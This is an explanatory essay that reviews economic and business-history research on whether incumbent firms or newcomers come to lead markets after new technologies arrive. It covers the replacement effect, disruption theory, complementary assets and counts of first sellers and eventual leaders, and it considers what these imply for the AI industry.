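# Do Incumbents or Newcomers Lead When a General-Purpose Technology Arrives? Historical Base Rates and What They Imply for AI

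## What counts as an incumbent, a newcomer and a technology transition?

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions easier. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and AI is the current candidate. Each arrival sets off a transition, a period in which the new technology overtakes an older one and an industry forms around it. The companies that come to lead that industry are sometimes incumbents, which already sold the older products, and sometimes newcomers, which did not. Economists and business historians have counted cases of each, and their counts offer some guide to how many companies will be building the most capable AI systems in a few years and whether safety practices will survive if other companies take the lead.

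Counts of incumbent and newcomer successes depend a good deal on definitions, as the recent history of AI shows. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, and Google used it in its search engine. OpenAI, a laboratory that had opened in 2015 and had never sold a search engine, released ChatGPT in November 2022. This case counts as a success for an established company if leading means making the breakthrough, but for a newcomer if it means bringing the technology to a mass public. Whether Google is an incumbent is also debatable. It is one if chatbots replace web search, but if chatbots are a separate business, Google entered from another industry.

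### General-purpose technologies and their dates

In the mid-1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three tests for a general-purpose technology. It must spread to most sectors (pervasiveness), get better over time and so keep lowering its users' costs (improvement), and make new products and processes easier to invent and produce (innovation spawning). Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) applied these tests to electricity and information technology in the United States.

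Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies pass each of these tests to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from ordinary ones only in degree. The tests for innovation spawning and pervasiveness also partly overlap, since a technology that spawns innovation has spread into the work of invention. The two best-documented cases differ too. Electricity spread more widely and evenly across industries, while the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had.

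The list of past cases is partly a matter of judgment. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a short note by a US government science body, names steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the Internet. Jovanovic and Rousseau treat most of the last three as a single information-technology era. Counting these as one case or three matters because the whole sample may contain fewer than a dozen cases.

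Dates raise a similar problem. Jovanovic and Rousseau start an era when the technology reaches one percent diffusion in the median sector. For electricity, they measured the share of horsepower that came from electric motors in each of 15 manufacturing industries. A straight line between the median industry's 1890 and 1900 shares crosses one percent in about 1894. For information technology, they measured the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors, and the median sector reached one percent in 1971. They end an era when the adoption curve flattens, which happened around 1929 for electricity. Adoption of information technology was still rising when their data stopped in the early 2000s.

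Anyone can apply the rule and get the same answer. But horsepower and capital stock are different measures, and Jovanovic and Rousseau do not insist that one percent is the right threshold. They mention earlier dates that a reader might prefer. Thomas Edison's central power station on Pearl Street in New York was running by 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

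A gap of 12 or 19 years can change which companies count as established. In 1882 Edison's company was a start-up competing with gas lighting. By 1894 its successor, General Electric, was a major supplier of electrical equipment. The one-percent date suits questions about productivity across the whole economy. For questions about companies, the date of the first commercial sale is usually better, because the early competition may be over by the time the median sector reaches one percent.

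### Who invented, who sold and who led

A company can be first with the technology, first with a product on sale, or first to build up a market, and the consequences may differ in each case. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, respond to claims about first movers by asking "first mover in what?" Popular accounts tend to credit one company with having the idea, selling the first product and dominating the market.

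*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) defines the roles in a new product category precisely enough to count them. Inventors develop the patents or important technologies behind the category, and there are often several of them. The study also tracks the first company to build a working model, which can be grouped with the inventors here. The market pioneer is the first company to sell in the category, and the early leader has the largest market share during the early growth phase. The study then records who leads the market at the time of the research, often decades later. This gives four roles: inventor, first seller, early leader and leader a generation later.

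Different organizations filled the roles in mainframe computers. Much of the early research took place in many places at once during the Second World War, and the University of Pennsylvania built the ENIAC, which most historians regard as the first working machine. Remington Rand made the first sale, a Univac for the Census Bureau, in 1951. IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. In personal computers, a small company called MITS was the first to sell, in 1975. IBM entered in 1981 and led the category when Golder and Tellis did their research, though it later left the business.

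People tend to remember a market's eventual leader as its pioneer. Many consider Apple the pioneer of personal computers, although MITS preceded it and dozens of other companies entered at about the same time as Apple. Surveys have a similar problem. In one widely used business database, 52 percent of businesses described themselves as pioneers, including several competitors in the same product category. According to that database, almost half of all pioneers lead their markets. Golder and Tellis instead identified the first company to sell each product from reports published when the product was new, and found that only 4 of 36 first sellers (11 percent) still led. Some of the difference arises because pioneers that had gone out of business could not answer a survey.

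There is also an economic reason to distinguish inventing a technology from selling it. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, points out that inventors usually know what they can build and roughly what it will cost, but often do not know what companies in other industries could do with it. He calls this missing information entrepreneurial knowledge, and argues that it is especially scarce for technologies with many possible uses. Once a product is on the market, rivals can learn things they could not learn from the invention alone, by watching what customers buy and asking what else they would pay for.

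Separating early from later leadership matters because results can reverse. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by Boulding and Christen in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable, on average, after that. A study covering only the first ten years would have missed the reversal. The winner can also depend on whether a study measures profit, market share or survival. Most studies use market share because it is the easiest to measure.

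### Kinds of company

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, define an incumbent as a company that, when the new product was first sold, was making and selling products of the generation just before it. A company's age and size don't matter, so even a huge company is a newcomer if it wasn't making and selling those earlier products.

The definition works well when there is an older product to compare with, but six of the innovations in Chandy and Tellis's sample had none. For the telephone answering machine, for instance, they treat the human answering service as the previous generation. This is sensible but requires judgment, and a general-purpose technology that replaces parts of many older products and services will require many such judgments.

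Newcomers are a mixed group. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, sorted the companies that entered the computer disk-drive industry between 1977 and 1997 into four types:

- Diversifying entrants already existed in some other industry.
- Spinoffs (they write "spin-outs") had founders who had worked for a disk-drive company in the year before, and no formal connection to that company.
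- Incumbent-backed ventures were subsidiaries, joint ventures and the like, with ties to companies already making disk drives.
- The remaining start-ups had no direct connection to the industry.

Of 153 entrants to the disk-drive business, 40 were spinoffs. Agarwal and colleagues call any company already in that business an incumbent, whereas Chandy and Tellis use the word for a company that sold the products that came before. A start-up that entered disk drives in 1978 could therefore be a newcomer by Chandy and Tellis's definition and, within a few years, an incumbent by Agarwal and colleagues' definition.

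Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, classifies car makers a little differently. He separates companies that diversified from related industries, new companies whose founders had run businesses in those industries, spinoffs from existing car makers, and new companies whose founders had neither background. Because he considers the founders' experience as well as the company's, a new car company founded by the former head of a related business is in a different category from one set up by a group of investors.

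The distinctions matter because the types perform differently. *The birth of capabilities* (Helfat and Lieberman, 2002) found that the closer a company's existing resources are to what a new industry requires, the more likely the company is to enter, survive and prosper. *The capabilities of new firms* (Klepper, 2002) notes that diversifying companies typically outperform new ones, but that later start-ups displace them in some industries. A prediction that "newcomers will lead" could therefore refer to a wealthy company from a neighboring industry or to a start-up, and evidence that one will lead is only weak evidence that the other will.

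A company's type also depends on how broadly one defines the industry. In 1981, IBM was a diversifying entrant in personal computers, arriving six years after the first seller, but it was the incumbent in the computer industry as a whole, which it had dominated for a quarter of a century. A tally of transitions would therefore record IBM's success as a newcomer's win under the narrower definition and an incumbent's under the broader one.

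Researchers disagree about where to draw such boundaries. Golder and Tellis classify Xerox as a follower in copying machines, because 3M had sold its Thermofax copier since 1950 and some 30 companies were making copiers when Xerox introduced its own in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered a separate product, the plain-paper copier. Golder and Tellis have a good reason to prefer broad categories, because if categories are narrow enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own niche and no evidence could count against the idea that pioneers win. But plain paper mattered to office workers, so the objection has some merit. The safest practice is to fix the boundary before looking up who won.

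### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases. If newcomers led 30 of 100 comparable transitions, their base rate is 30 percent, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next transition should start with that estimate. Deciding which transitions are comparable is the hard part.

Chandy and Tellis studied 53 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products and found that newcomers were the first to sell 53 percent of them. The figure was 73 percent for innovations from before the Second World War and 26 percent for later ones, which implies 22 of 30 and 6 of 23. Someone forecasting whether a newcomer will be the first to sell the next radical office product could reasonably start from either 53 percent or 26 percent. The postwar cases resemble the present more closely, but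 they make up less than half of the sample. All three percentages describe first sellers and don't directly measure who led the market afterwards.

There are far fewer cases for general-purpose technologies. Suppose, for illustration, that newcomers led four of six past transitions. The observed rate is 67 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 percent, and any true rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the record. Forty wins in sixty would give the same observed rate with an interval of roughly 53 to 78 percent. With only six cases, reclassifying one ambiguous company, such as IBM, changes the observed rate by 17 percentage points.

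Even that wide interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and technology transitions overlap. Semiconductors made the personal computer possible, the personal computer brought the Internet into homes, and some of the same companies competed in more than one of these markets. Six overlapping cases may carry about as much information as three or four independent ones.

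A forecaster can enlarge the sample, and so narrow the interval around the base rate, by including ordinary products that marketing researchers study, such as dishwashers and disposable diapers. But those products never spread through the economy as electricity did, so how often newcomers won in household goods may be a poor guide to a technology that changes most industries at once.

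## Why would a company fail to lead with its own invention?

Household goods are a useful guide to electricity only if companies win and lose for similar reasons in both. Researchers have proposed several reasons why an established company might fail to lead with something it invented or had every chance to adopt. It may gain little by replacing a product that already makes money. It may lack the right skills, find that the new business interferes with the old one, or dismiss a product that its best customers don't want. An inventor that avoids all these problems can still lose to a rival with better factories and a bigger sales force.

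### The incentive to replace a profitable product

Suppose a company makes a profit of 60 a year from a product that nobody else sells, and a new technology would raise that to 100. The company gains 40 by introducing it. A newcomer that introduced the same technology and took over the market would gain the full 100, because it has no old profit to lose. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difference in incentives in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, sets out the assumptions behind it.

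Arrow considered a new process that lowers the cost of making an existing product, and assumed that its inventor held a perfect and permanent patent. He also assumed that the incumbent was safe from competition in both the old technology and the new one, so a company that did nothing would keep its 60 forever. The new technology in the example is what Arrow called drastic, meaning so much cheaper that its owner can set its price without regard to the old one. Arrow showed that a newcomer that was earning nothing before also has more to gain than the incumbent from smaller improvements.

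With a drastic innovation, a newcomer gains more than the incumbent by an amount equal to the incumbent's existing profit. In the example, that difference is 60 whether the new technology is worth 100 or 1,000. But at 1,000 the incumbent still gains 940, so it has little reason to hold back. The replacement effect should therefore be proportionally smallest for the most valuable technologies. It may still slow a company down early on, when the choice is between a small new product and a large old one.

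In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery replied that an incumbent can't always count on keeping its old profit, because someone else may introduce the new technology. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 if it gets the patent. If a newcomer gets it instead, and the old product remains a fair substitute, the newcomer earns 50 and the incumbent 20. The newcomer would then pay up to 50 for the patent, while the incumbent would pay up to 80, the difference between what it earns by winning and by losing.

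The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because competition would cut the industry's total profit from 100 to 70, and keeping the newcomer out prevents that loss. Economists call this the efficiency effect. It disappears if the new technology makes the old product worthless, because the newcomer would then earn the full 100 and each company would pay up to 100 for the technology.

Gilbert and Newbery treated research as an auction in which the highest spender is certain to win the patent, and they assumed that the patent was the only way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that they also implicitly assumed the patent could not be sold afterwards. If companies can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. One company still ends up with the whole market, but the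 newcomer is as likely to buy the incumbent's patent as the incumbent is to buy the newcomer's.

The assumption that research is certain to succeed matters even more. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) assumes instead that research spending only improves a company's chances, and finds that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and usually loses the patent. To see why, suppose in the example that the new technology would make the old product worthless and a rival has a 50 percent chance of inventing it. An incumbent that does nothing can expect to earn 30, half of its current 60, so it gains 70 by inventing the technology itself. The newcomer gains the full 100. The two gains are equal only if the rival is certain to succeed.

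Reinganum's result is less likely to hold when the old product remains a good substitute. With the earlier figures of 50 and 20, the incumbent has more to gain than the newcomer once the newcomer's chance of success passes 25 percent. Gilbert reports that in plausible numerical examples, the incumbent can invest at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

A company's research experience can also affect whether it leads. In models like Reinganum's, past research has no effect on a company's current chance of a discovery, so, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, nobody can pull ahead. At the other extreme, if progress is certain and cumulative, even a slight lead can persuade rivals to give up. Models with both experience and luck usually favor the leader, according to Gilbert, but in some of them the leader eases off, relying on what it already knows, while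 a follower spends more to catch up.

When the invention is a new product, an incumbent can sell the old and new versions side by side to different customers. It may then earn more from the new product than a newcomer that has nothing else to sell. Gilbert concludes that the newcomer's advantage is most likely to hold when competition in the old product is intense and the innovation makes that product obsolete.

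Theory points both ways on whether incumbents will innovate first. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines the question among makers of computer disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Incumbents lagged behind newcomers in innovation, even though they had strong reasons to get in first and substantially lower costs. Igami estimates that cannibalization, the loss of old sales to one's own new product, explains at least 57 percent of the gap. The estimate depends on a model of the companies' choices and covers only one industry, but it suggests that cannibalization can outweigh both the incentive to get in first and a cost advantage.

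Research on patents also points to motivation. In *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, J.P. Eggers describes a study he did with Aseem Kaul of patents that combined ideas in unusual ways, in industries including medical devices, semiconductors and cars. Established companies produced most of these inventions, and the most capable ones usually succeeded when they tried. But they tried less often, because what they were already doing worked. Companies that were struggling in a field took bigger risks there, often without the skills to succeed. The study covered only invention, though, and a company with a radical patent may never sell anything based on it.

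### Skills, habits and shared reputations

Sometimes an incumbent wants to lead but can't. In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished competence-enhancing breakthroughs, which build on an industry's existing skills, from competence-destroying ones, which make those skills obsolete. They studied the histories of cement, airlines and minicomputers and found that established companies tended to introduce the competence-enhancing breakthroughs and newcomers the competence-destroying ones.

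The distinction between competence-enhancing and competence-destroying breakthroughs makes sense, but it is hard to apply in advance. Calling a breakthrough competence-destroying because the incumbents failed only restates that they failed. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would have to list the skills the new technology needs and check who has them.

A company can also have all the right skills and still misjudge a product. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. From one generation to the next, the parts changed less than the way they worked together, which Henderson and Clark called architectural innovation, and the leading company repeatedly lost its lead. They argued that a company organizes its teams and their communication around the layout of its current product, so when that layout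 changes, its engineers still look for problems in the usual places.

Kasper Instruments, an early leader in these machines, examined a successful rival machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of its own. But Canon had redesigned how the parts interacted, and Kasper's engineers missed the significance of the changes.

A company that knows it has such habits could set up an independent unit with its own staff and methods. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, explain why this may not be enough. Some assets, such as a credit rating or a reputation, belong to the whole company however it arranges its divisions. During the 2008 financial crisis, the losses of one small unit of the insurer AIG cut off credit to all the others. If old and new customers want different things from the same reputation, running the two businesses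 together can cost more than running them apart, which economists call a diseconomy of scope.

IBM's personal-computer unit worked quickly and used an open design, but mainframe customers who bought its PCs began to see faults in those machines as a sign of trouble at IBM as a whole.

Microsoft had a similar conflict over the web browser in the late 1990s. Netscape had designed its browser so that programs could run inside it on any kind of computer, which threatened Windows. Microsoft set up a separate engineering group to compete with Netscape, and it grew to more than 4,000 people. The group needed Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, to run everywhere too, including on Apple's Macintosh, but the Windows group wanted new programs to depend on Windows. Microsoft also gave AOL, an Internet provider, access to the Windows desktop in return for making Internet Explorer its default browser,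 which helped the browser but hurt MSN, Microsoft's own online service.

Once Microsoft was clearly winning the browser war, its senior managers put the Windows group in charge of the browser. Many employees who had hoped to build Internet businesses left. Microsoft kept its enormous profits from Windows and Office but had little part in the rise of search or social networks. Bresnahan and colleagues don't call this a mistake, since nobody can know whether an independent browser business would have earned more.

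An independent browser could also have reduced the value of Windows, so the replacement effect may partly explain Microsoft's retreat. IBM is a clearer example of the harm from sharing a reputation, because that harm began before the personal computer looked like a threat to mainframes. Bresnahan and colleagues chose both companies because they were important and well documented, and both retreated, so the two cases can show how the problem arises but not how often. Sharing a reputation can just as easily help, as when Coca-Cola uses one brand to sell many different drinks.

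### Disruption theory and its 77 cases

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered the best-known explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), which grew out of research on disk drives. Good managers listen to their most profitable customers and keep improving the product for them, until it does more than many customers need. A newcomer then sells a simpler, cheaper product that is worse by the usual measures to the least demanding customers or to people who had never bought one before. The incumbent could make it too, but the profits look small and its best customers aren't interested. The newcomer's product improves until those customers want it as well, and by then the incumbent is in trouble.

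Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor applied the theory to dozens of industries. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 of those cases for four elements of the theory. They surveyed and interviewed 79 experts without mentioning disruption until the end. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh accepted the answer that favored Christensen.

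| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | Local butchers had used the same tools and methods for decades before large meatpackers replaced them |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | Hand-drawn animation lost to computer animation because it cost too much |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | Regulation kept US airlines from competing on price until 1978 |
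| Incumbents floundered | 48 | Department stores coexisted with catalog sales |
| All four | 7 | |

Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the cases that fit the theory well. Seven is a low count for examples chosen by the theory's own proponents. If the four elements were unrelated, four or five of the 77 cases would have had all of them by chance. The theory also holds that incumbents fail to use their ability to respond, but the figure of 47 measures only whether they had that ability.

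Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) that the test of Christensen's theory was partly unfair. Christensen meant to explain why well-run companies fail, so Gans would drop the 24 cases in which incumbents weren't improving. He would also ignore whether incumbents had exceeded customers' needs, since a company can serve its current customers perfectly and still get into trouble. He would then count how many incumbents in the remaining 53 cases suffered a blow they never recovered from, which is a stricter standard than floundering.

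Gans's version is a reasonable test of a simpler theory, but the totals in the table can't settle whether that theory is right. They imply only that incumbents floundered in between 24 and 48 of the 53 cases, and fewer would meet the stricter standard. Baatartogtokh replied that going beyond customers' needs is essential because it gives the newcomer its opening. That is a fair reading of Christensen and Raynor, who wrote that this almost always happens. If Gans is right that it is a side issue, the theory explains much less about where the newcomer's first customers come from.

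Other defenders objected to the method. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman debated the study in the same journal in 2016. Vázquez Sampere argued that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries and that the theory has more than four elements. The first objection is partly fair, since many of the verdicts must rest on one person's judgment. But if the theory requires more elements, the number of cases that have all of them cannot rise.

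Martin Bienenstock argued that Christensen never tried to explain every decline. In his view, the theory identifies which inferior products are likely to take a leader's customers, so the share of cases with all four elements is meaningless. To test whether the theory does this, researchers would need to track inferior products that failed as well as those that succeeded. For example, Christensen and Joseph Bower expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace larger ones, but manufacturers later stopped making the 1.8-inch drives. Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to overtake X-rays and other radiation imaging, but it hasn't.

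Incumbents floundered in 62 percent of the 48 cases, but that share is not a base rate. Christensen and Raynor picked the cases because they thought incumbents had lost.

King and Baatartogtokh suggest other causes that have little to do with managers' judgment. In at least 40 percent of the cases, large-scale production became more advantageous, leaving room for fewer companies, old or new. Some incumbents were already weak from old commitments, such as the pensions and health care that American steel companies had promised their workers. In at least 30 percent of the cases, newcomers outnumbered incumbents in a rush to try new business models.

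Newcomers as a group can lead most of the time even when each incumbent has better odds than each newcomer, because there are more newcomers. If five incumbents and 45 newcomers enter a market and each company has the same chance, a newcomer will lead 90 percent of the time. If each incumbent is three times as likely to lead as each newcomer, a newcomer will still lead 75 percent of the time.

### The assets around an invention

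None of these explanations covers an inventor that has the skills, wants to lead and has no old product to protect. EMI, a British music and electronics company, was in roughly that position when it brought the CT scanner to the United States in 1973. The scanner was a major advance in medical imaging, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, later shared a Nobel Prize. EMI lost its lead within about six years and soon left the business. General Electric, which already sold X-ray machines to hospitals, became the leader.

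David Teece used the scanner as an example in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). He starts with how easily others can copy an invention. An inventor with a strong patent, or a secret that rivals can't work out, has time to license the invention or build a business around it. But patents often protect less than people assume. Gilbert cites several studies that found them weak in many industries.

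If copying is easy, the outcome depends on complementary assets, which are the things besides the invention that a company needs to profit from it, such as factories, distribution, customers or computing power. An inventor can rent some of these, such as ordinary trucks and warehouses, so a rival gains little by owning them. Others are scarce and specific to the product. Hospitals that bought a scanner needed training and maintenance, and General Electric had the staff and customer relationships to provide them. EMI had to build both while rivals were copying its machine.

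An inventor can also lose early, while companies are still trying out different designs, because someone else finds a better one. Teece argues that once buyers settle on a standard design, competition shifts to price and volume, and the owners of factories and distribution networks gain the advantage.

In this account, incumbents often win, but only because they often own the right assets. A company entering from another industry with the same assets would do as well, which fits Helfat and Lieberman's finding that companies do better in new industries close to their existing resources. The new technology can also make an asset worthless. Large stores gave the bookseller Borders an advantage over small bookshops, but King and Baatartogtokh describe how online sales turned those stores into a burden. When Amazon took some of its customers, Borders could no longer cover its fixed costs.

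Teece argued from examples he selected, so his framework provides no success rate. But it is more practical for forecasting than the theories of competence-destroying innovation and disruption, because a forecaster can usually find out who owns the factories and customer relationships before the outcome is known.

### When does each theory favor the incumbent?

| Explanation | Conditions that favor the incumbent |
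|---|---|
| Replacement effect | Its old profits are small compared with the new ones, so it has almost as much to gain as a newcomer |
| Preemption | A newcomer is likely to enter, the old product would still compete with the new one, and spending more on research reliably brings success |
| Uncertain invention | The old product would remain a good substitute, and a rival has a substantial chance of success |
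| Competence | The new technology uses skills that the incumbent already has |
| Architectural innovation | The parts change, but the way they work together does not |
| Diseconomies of scope | Old and new customers want the same things from the company |
| Disruption | The new product appeals to the incumbent's best customers from the start |
| Complementary assets | The invention is easy to copy, and the incumbent owns scarce assets that the new product needs |

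The same company can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Microsoft had a valuable product to defend and controlled the main way of getting software to users. Preemption and complementary assets therefore both favored it in browsers, and it won that market. It then left most of the new Internet businesses to others, which is consistent with diseconomies of scope.

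## What do counts across many products show?

Because case studies like Microsoft's can't show how often incumbents win, several researchers since the early 1990s have counted outcomes across dozens of products. Incumbents and newcomers are about equally likely to sell a new kind of product first. But the first seller rarely comes to lead the market, and in one count that also classified the eventual leaders, most were large incumbents.

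### Who sells first

Chandy and Tellis tested the "incumbent's curse," the common belief that large, established companies rarely introduce radical products. They started with 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They listed the 93 most significant innovations in those categories since 1850 and found reliable information on 64. Three experts scored each innovation from 1 to 9 on how much its core technology differed from that of earlier products, and on how much more it offered customers. The 53 that averaged at least 5 on both scales counted as radical.

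Chandy and Tellis sorted the first sellers by size as well as by incumbency. They report percentages, and working back from these gives the number of innovations in each group:

| First seller | 2,500 employees or fewer | More than 2,500 employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 22 (42%) | 6 (11%) | 28 (53%) |
| Incumbent | 9 (17%) | 16 (30%) | 25 (47%) |
| Total | 31 (58%) | 22 (42%) | 53 |

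Newcomers lead by only three innovations, so reclassifying two would put incumbents ahead. The six large newcomers were probably established firms entering from other industries, since few start-ups have 2,500 employees.

In the census data that Chandy and Tellis collected, large companies never made up more than 0.25 percent of US manufacturers, yet they were first with 42 percent of the innovations. This comparison somewhat overstates how well they did, because most small manufacturers would never have tried to build a product like a television.

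An incumbent's success in this count also doesn't mean incumbents in general saw the opportunity. Haloid, later renamed Xerox, was a medium-sized supplier of photographic copiers when it took up dry copying in the 1940s. Kodak and other large incumbents had already turned the technology down.

After the Second World War, newcomers' share of innovations fell from 73 to 26 percent. The share from companies with 2,500 employees or fewer fell even more, from 83 percent (25 of 30) to 26 percent (6 of 23), so at least 16 of the 22 smaller newcomers in the table must date from before the war. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a change as big as the one in newcomers' share only about once in a thousand tries.

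Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons for the reversal. Products became more complex, which favored companies with money and research laboratories. Large companies also reorganized after the war into divisions responsible for their own profits, so one division could develop a product that threatened another's. Seiko, for example, dominated mechanical watches when a contest between two of its divisions produced the first quartz watch, in 1969.

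Chandy and Tellis's example of a strong laboratory is General Electric, which introduced the fluorescent lamp in 1938 while it led in incandescent lighting. The date makes it an odd example for a postwar change. They had no measures of how companies organized their research, and they present both reasons as tentative.

The kinds of products changed too. Many of the earlier innovations, such as the electric washing machine and the toaster, brought electricity to jobs that people had done by hand or with simple tools, and the makers of those tools had little reason to know about motors or heating elements. Many of the later ones, such as the compact disc and the DVD, replaced other electronic products, so the incumbents already had much of the necessary skill. Some companies also appear repeatedly. Sony and Philips, separately or together, were first with 6 of the 31 postwar innovations on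 the full list of 64, so the later period contains fewer independent cases than innovations.

If the mix of products is the main reason for the reversal, a product's date matters less than the age of the technology behind it. Most of the prewar cases come from a time when electricity was still spreading, so they may be a better guide to the early decades of a general-purpose technology than the more recent postwar cases.

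Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, found almost the same overall split in a different kind of sample. They included every platform technology ever sold, whether or not it caught on, in seven markets: electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. A platform technology rests on its own scientific principle, so incandescent and LED lamps are two technologies, while a better filament only improves the incandescent lamp.

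Going by the paper's percentages, newcomers introduced 19 of the 36 technologies (53 percent) and incumbents introduced 17. The electronics company RCA counts as a newcomer because it had not sold lighting before it introduced LEDs in 1971.

The sample also allows a fairer test of disruption theory than the 77 cases that King and Baatartogtokh checked, because the theory's proponents had picked those. Newcomers introduced 8 of the 17 technologies that started out worse than the existing one on the main measure of performance, whereas Christensen expected them to introduce most. Only 2 of the 17 were cheaper than the existing technology at first, although under the theory most should have been. According to Sood and Tellis, Christensen was right that a low price makes a new technology more dangerous to the old one, but few new technologies start with that advantage.

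### From the first sale to a mass market

*Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) traces 29 radical innovations from concept to mass market, which took at least 50 years on average. Of the companies that were first to sell an innovation, 76 percent, or about 22 of 29, failed to launch it in the broader market. The figure covers first sellers of every type, so it doesn't show whether incumbents or newcomers replaced them.

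Golder and colleagues divided the long development period into four stages and found that a stage lasted longer when one company led at the start and another at the end. A change of leader may cause delay, since the new leader has to learn what the old one knew. But a long stage could also cause the change, because it gives the first leader more time to run out of money or patience.

An article in strategy+business also reports that companies that create new markets rarely turn them into mass markets. The reason it gives is that the skills and attitudes that help with discovery and invention differ from those that help a company reach the average customer.

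The gap between a first sale and a mass-market launch can even change which company counts as first. Chandy and Tellis name Raytheon as the first seller of microwave ovens, in 1953. Golder and Tellis credit Raytheon with the first working model but name Amana as the first seller, in 1966. The answer depends on whether restaurant ovens and home ovens count as one product or two, and either choice is reasonable.

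### Who leads later

Golder and Tellis followed companies in 36 product categories well beyond the mass-market launch. Seventeen were consumer goods, and 12 came from a list of brands that led their markets in 1923, most of which still led in 1983. Golder and Tellis added the other seven, which each had a famous pioneer, such as instant photography, to give pioneers a better chance. Even so, first sellers did much worse than early leaders, the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

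| Outcome by the time of the study | First sellers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Had stopped selling under the original brand | 17 of 36 (47%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 4 of 36 (11%) | 19 of 36 (53%) |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the first seller. The delay was 19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and 5 years in later ones. In the postwar categories, the first seller typically led for only about 5 years, often while sales were still small.

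This comparison favors early leaders, because by definition they had already beaten their rivals once. The 1923 list could also make them look more durable than they usually are, since it consists largely of brands that lasted. But the result doesn't depend on that list. Among the 17 consumer goods in the first group, 8 early leaders still led, compared with 1 first seller.

The company that leads once a market is growing quickly is therefore much more likely to lead in the long run than the company that opened the market. Even so, its chance of still leading several decades later is only about even.

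Pioneers that lost the lead didn't necessarily lose money. Golder and Tellis measured market share, and a pioneer may have earned a good return before it left the market. They also counted a brand as failed if it disappeared, even if better marketing might have saved it.

Many of the eventual leaders belonged to large, established companies, though Golder and Tellis didn't classify them as incumbents or newcomers. Procter & Gamble brands led 5 of the 17 consumer goods in the first group, including disposable diapers, laundry detergent and dandruff shampoo. The company was a newcomer to diapers but an incumbent when it introduced a liquid version of its Tide detergent.

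Abel's 1995 doctoral dissertation, *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, classifies both the first entrants and the eventual leaders in 52 categories of consumer and industrial products. Small newcomers made up the largest share of first entrants, at 46 percent, but large incumbents made up 59.5 percent of the companies that came to dominate. Only 4 of the 52 first entrants remained market leaders. The companies that came to dominate entered an average of 9.3 years after the first entrant, and the newcomers among them had usually entered after another company.

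Abel's explanation is close to Teece's. To stay ahead, the first entrant had to match the strongest follower's other capabilities, such as production and marketing. That proved much harder than the follower's task of copying and improving the product. Abel's count is the most direct evidence that newcomers can often sell first while incumbents usually lead later, but it is a single count and more than 30 years old.

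Sood and Tellis provide weaker support. They looked for cases in which a company using a new technology gained a larger market share than the biggest company using the old one. This happened with 8 of their 36 technologies: 5 of the 17 that incumbents introduced (29 percent) and 3 of the 19 that newcomers introduced (16 percent). In their statistical model, newcomers are also less likely to unseat a leader.

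However, eight events are very few for a model with six explanatory variables. A raw difference as large as the one between 5 of 17 and 3 of 19 would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. Also, the company that introduced a technology wasn't always the one that overtook the old leader. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, for example, but Samsung became the market leader. Sood and Tellis recorded no change when the old leader adopted the new technology and stayed in front, so their count misses one of the main ways incumbents succeed.

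### Products missing from the counts

Most of these samples contain only products that succeeded. Chandy and Tellis describe theirs as free of survival bias because it includes first sellers that later went out of business. This removes the bias for companies but not for products, because every product had to belong to a category that sold more than a million units in 1994. If newcomers launch most of the products that fail, their share of all attempts is higher than their share of this sample.

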